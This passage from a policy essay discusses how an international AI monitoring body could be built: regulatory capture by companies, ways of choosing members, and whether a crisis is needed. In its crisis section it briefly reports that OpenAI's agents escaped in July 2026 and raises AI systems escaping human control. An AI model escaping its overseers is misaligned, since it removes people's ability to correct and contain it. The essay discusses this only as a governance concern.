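Company leaders already sit beside heads of government. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce joined the leaders for a working lunch on subjects including regulation. In July the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members. They include the presidents or prime ministers of several countries, Huang, and senior figures from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The commission's priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people still offline. Company membership does little harm there, because the commission doesn't judge its own members' products.

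A monitoring body would have to do that. The case for giving companies a seat anyway is that they have the knowledge and the access. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the data on what AI can do and how it fails. Governments can't easily buy the same expertise. Britain's latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. That is less than 1% of the $110 billion in private AI investment that Wilkinson and colleagues cite for the United States.

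If engineers don't take part, an international body could write a reporting form that misses how agents fail in practice, or demand logs that nobody keeps. Companies may also follow rules more readily if they helped write them. No government has yet given an international body the right to enter a laboratory, so evaluators will depend on the companies' goodwill for some time.

The danger is capture, in which the companies under supervision come to control the supervisor. Suppose the members must decide whether to lower the reporting threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A company about to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be voting on whether it has to report that model. The same company might vote for a test that costs $20 million per model, because it could afford the test and a new competitor couldn't. Capture can therefore make rules too strict for small developers as well as too weak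 for large ones.

It can also happen without a vote. Officials who rely on a company for briefings, computing credits and future jobs may start to see problems as the company does. Keeping companies out of the council wouldn't prevent this, so the body would need its own technical staff, public registers of interests and limits on staff moving straight from the inspectorate to a developer.

The chemical weapons inspectorate is a useful precedent because it gets its information from private industry but gives chemical companies no vote on its council. AI developers could similarly have a legal duty to supply information and a committee through which they comment on forms and test methods. Smaller developers and makers of open-weight models should sit on that committee too. A company should also have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to correct errors and identify trade secrets in draft findings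 about itself. It should not vote on thresholds, budgets, findings or the publication date.

The Paris declaration differs in that states, companies and civil society groups all signed the same text. That works for a voluntary pledge, because each signatory speaks for itself, but it would be a bad model for a council. Ten companies, six states and four civil society groups signed, so in a simple majority vote the companies could have blocked any decision on their own and passed one with a single ally.

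### Three ways to choose the members

Proposals differ over whether to invite every state at once, begin without the United States and China, or begin with only those two. The Center on International Cooperation saw all three approaches in use in September 2026, in the UN's processes, the coalition behind the Call, and the American-Chinese deal on incidents.

A universal body would have the strongest claim to set rules for everyone. It would also be well suited to dealing with serious incidents, which can harm countries that have no developers. Guterres wants a framework of this kind, and China favours placing it at the UN. But the November resolution split the UN committee even though it created no new powers. A body that needed American consent would probably have to rely on voluntary reports, and one founded over American objections would have no authority over most frontier developers.

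**A coalition of the willing** could start sooner. Chatham House, in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), observes that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and wants Britain to help. Members could agree on a form for reporting incidents, share reports of those on their territory and pay for a common team of testers. They could examine open-weight models without anyone's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted independent evaluation at Paris, so they might also give members access to closed models.

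The coalition's weakness is its limited leverage. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries together about 10%. Coalition members could make testing a condition of selling AI in their markets, as the EU partly does, but a developer might respond by delaying its best models there. Wilkinson and colleagues find that worries about access to frontier technology have already made middle powers less willing to adopt strict rules. A threat to restrict market access would be more credible from a large group acting together, and the EU's participation would matter more than that of another ten small signatories.

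A body that began with the United States and China would cover about 90% of that computing power from the first day, and two governments can agree faster than the 193 members of the United Nations. The incident channel is a start, but the two governments have agreed in it only to warn each other, and neither has offered to let the other test its models.

Wilkinson and colleagues see no incentive for the United States to accept international limits when it can regulate its companies at home. They are right about American companies, but the United States can't use domestic law to find out what a Chinese developer is training. It could learn this through an exchange of information, which is becoming more valuable because China's best models are only months behind. The greater difficulty is that everyone else might gain little, since two rivals with a shared interest in secrecy might warn each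 other about a dangerous model and tell nobody else.

| Route | Share of the largest AI supercomputers' power | What it could do early | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All | Voluntary incident reports and help for countries without testers | American opposition and divided votes |
| Coalition first | At most about 10%, without the two leading powers | Common forms, shared testers and tests of open-weight models | No authority over American or Chinese developers |
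| US-China core | About 90% | Rapid warnings between the two governments | Secrecy, rivalry and no role for other states |

The coalition is the most practical place to develop forms and test methods, because it needs only its members' consent. It should let the United States or China join individual activities without joining the whole body. An American official who would never accept a global regulator might still want a copy of an incident report from Singapore. Britain could connect the coalition to the G20, which already includes both countries. Inspectors would still need permission from the American or Chinese government to enter a laboratory in that country.

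### Will it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that diplomacy alone can get that far. They argue that the main players' interests conflict too deeply for better summits and clearer principles to resolve the deadlock. A crisis might resolve it, because it shortens the time for decisions, weakens vetoes and makes inaction look worse than cooperation. The crisis could be a financial collapse caused by AI, an autonomous weapon that fires on the wrong target or a system that escapes human control.

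They cite the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, which led to agreements on nuclear safety; the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and tougher capital rules for banks; and the WannaCry cyberattack in 2017, which led to stronger national cybersecurity agencies. They present COVID-19 as a warning because governments responded without much coordination despite the scale of the harm. In their case studies, the successful responses drew on institutions and experts that already existed.

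The examples show that a crisis can help, but not that one is necessary. Governments founded FATF out of general concern about money laundering, not in response to a particular disaster. Researchers who look mainly at crises will also tend to miss agreements made without one. The paper acknowledges that crises have not reliably produced good governance.

Events since the paper appeared in March 2026 fit the argument fairly well. OpenAI's agents escaped in July, and by the end of September there had been a Security Council meeting, the Call and the American-Chinese deal. In Britain, Burnham said in November that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the national cybersecurity centre that month than in the previous six months combined. A government department had just suffered an attack that he suspected AI tools had enabled. He also cited a letter from the AI Security Institute,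 which feared that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. Together, the incidents and expert warnings made AI a higher political priority, but they did not persuade the United States to accept a global body.

A worse incident could change that, or it could make governments less willing to cooperate. If an American agent shut down part of China's power grid, Beijing might suspect an attack, and both governments might keep their evidence secret. Waiting for such a disaster is a bad plan even if it would persuade governments to cooperate, because the damage would be done before any new institution began work.

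Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing before a crisis. They want governments to draft treaty texts, give AI security institutes the authority to act in an emergency, fund tools for shutting models down and open back-channels between rivals. Companies would set up trusted ways of sharing information. Most of this would be useful even without a crisis. The treaty texts are the hardest part to get right, because nobody knows which kind of disaster they will have to address. Contact lists, incident forms and rehearsals can be ready sooner. A rehearsal in which an American laboratory has to warn Kenya within a day would quickly show whether anyone in either country knows whom to call.
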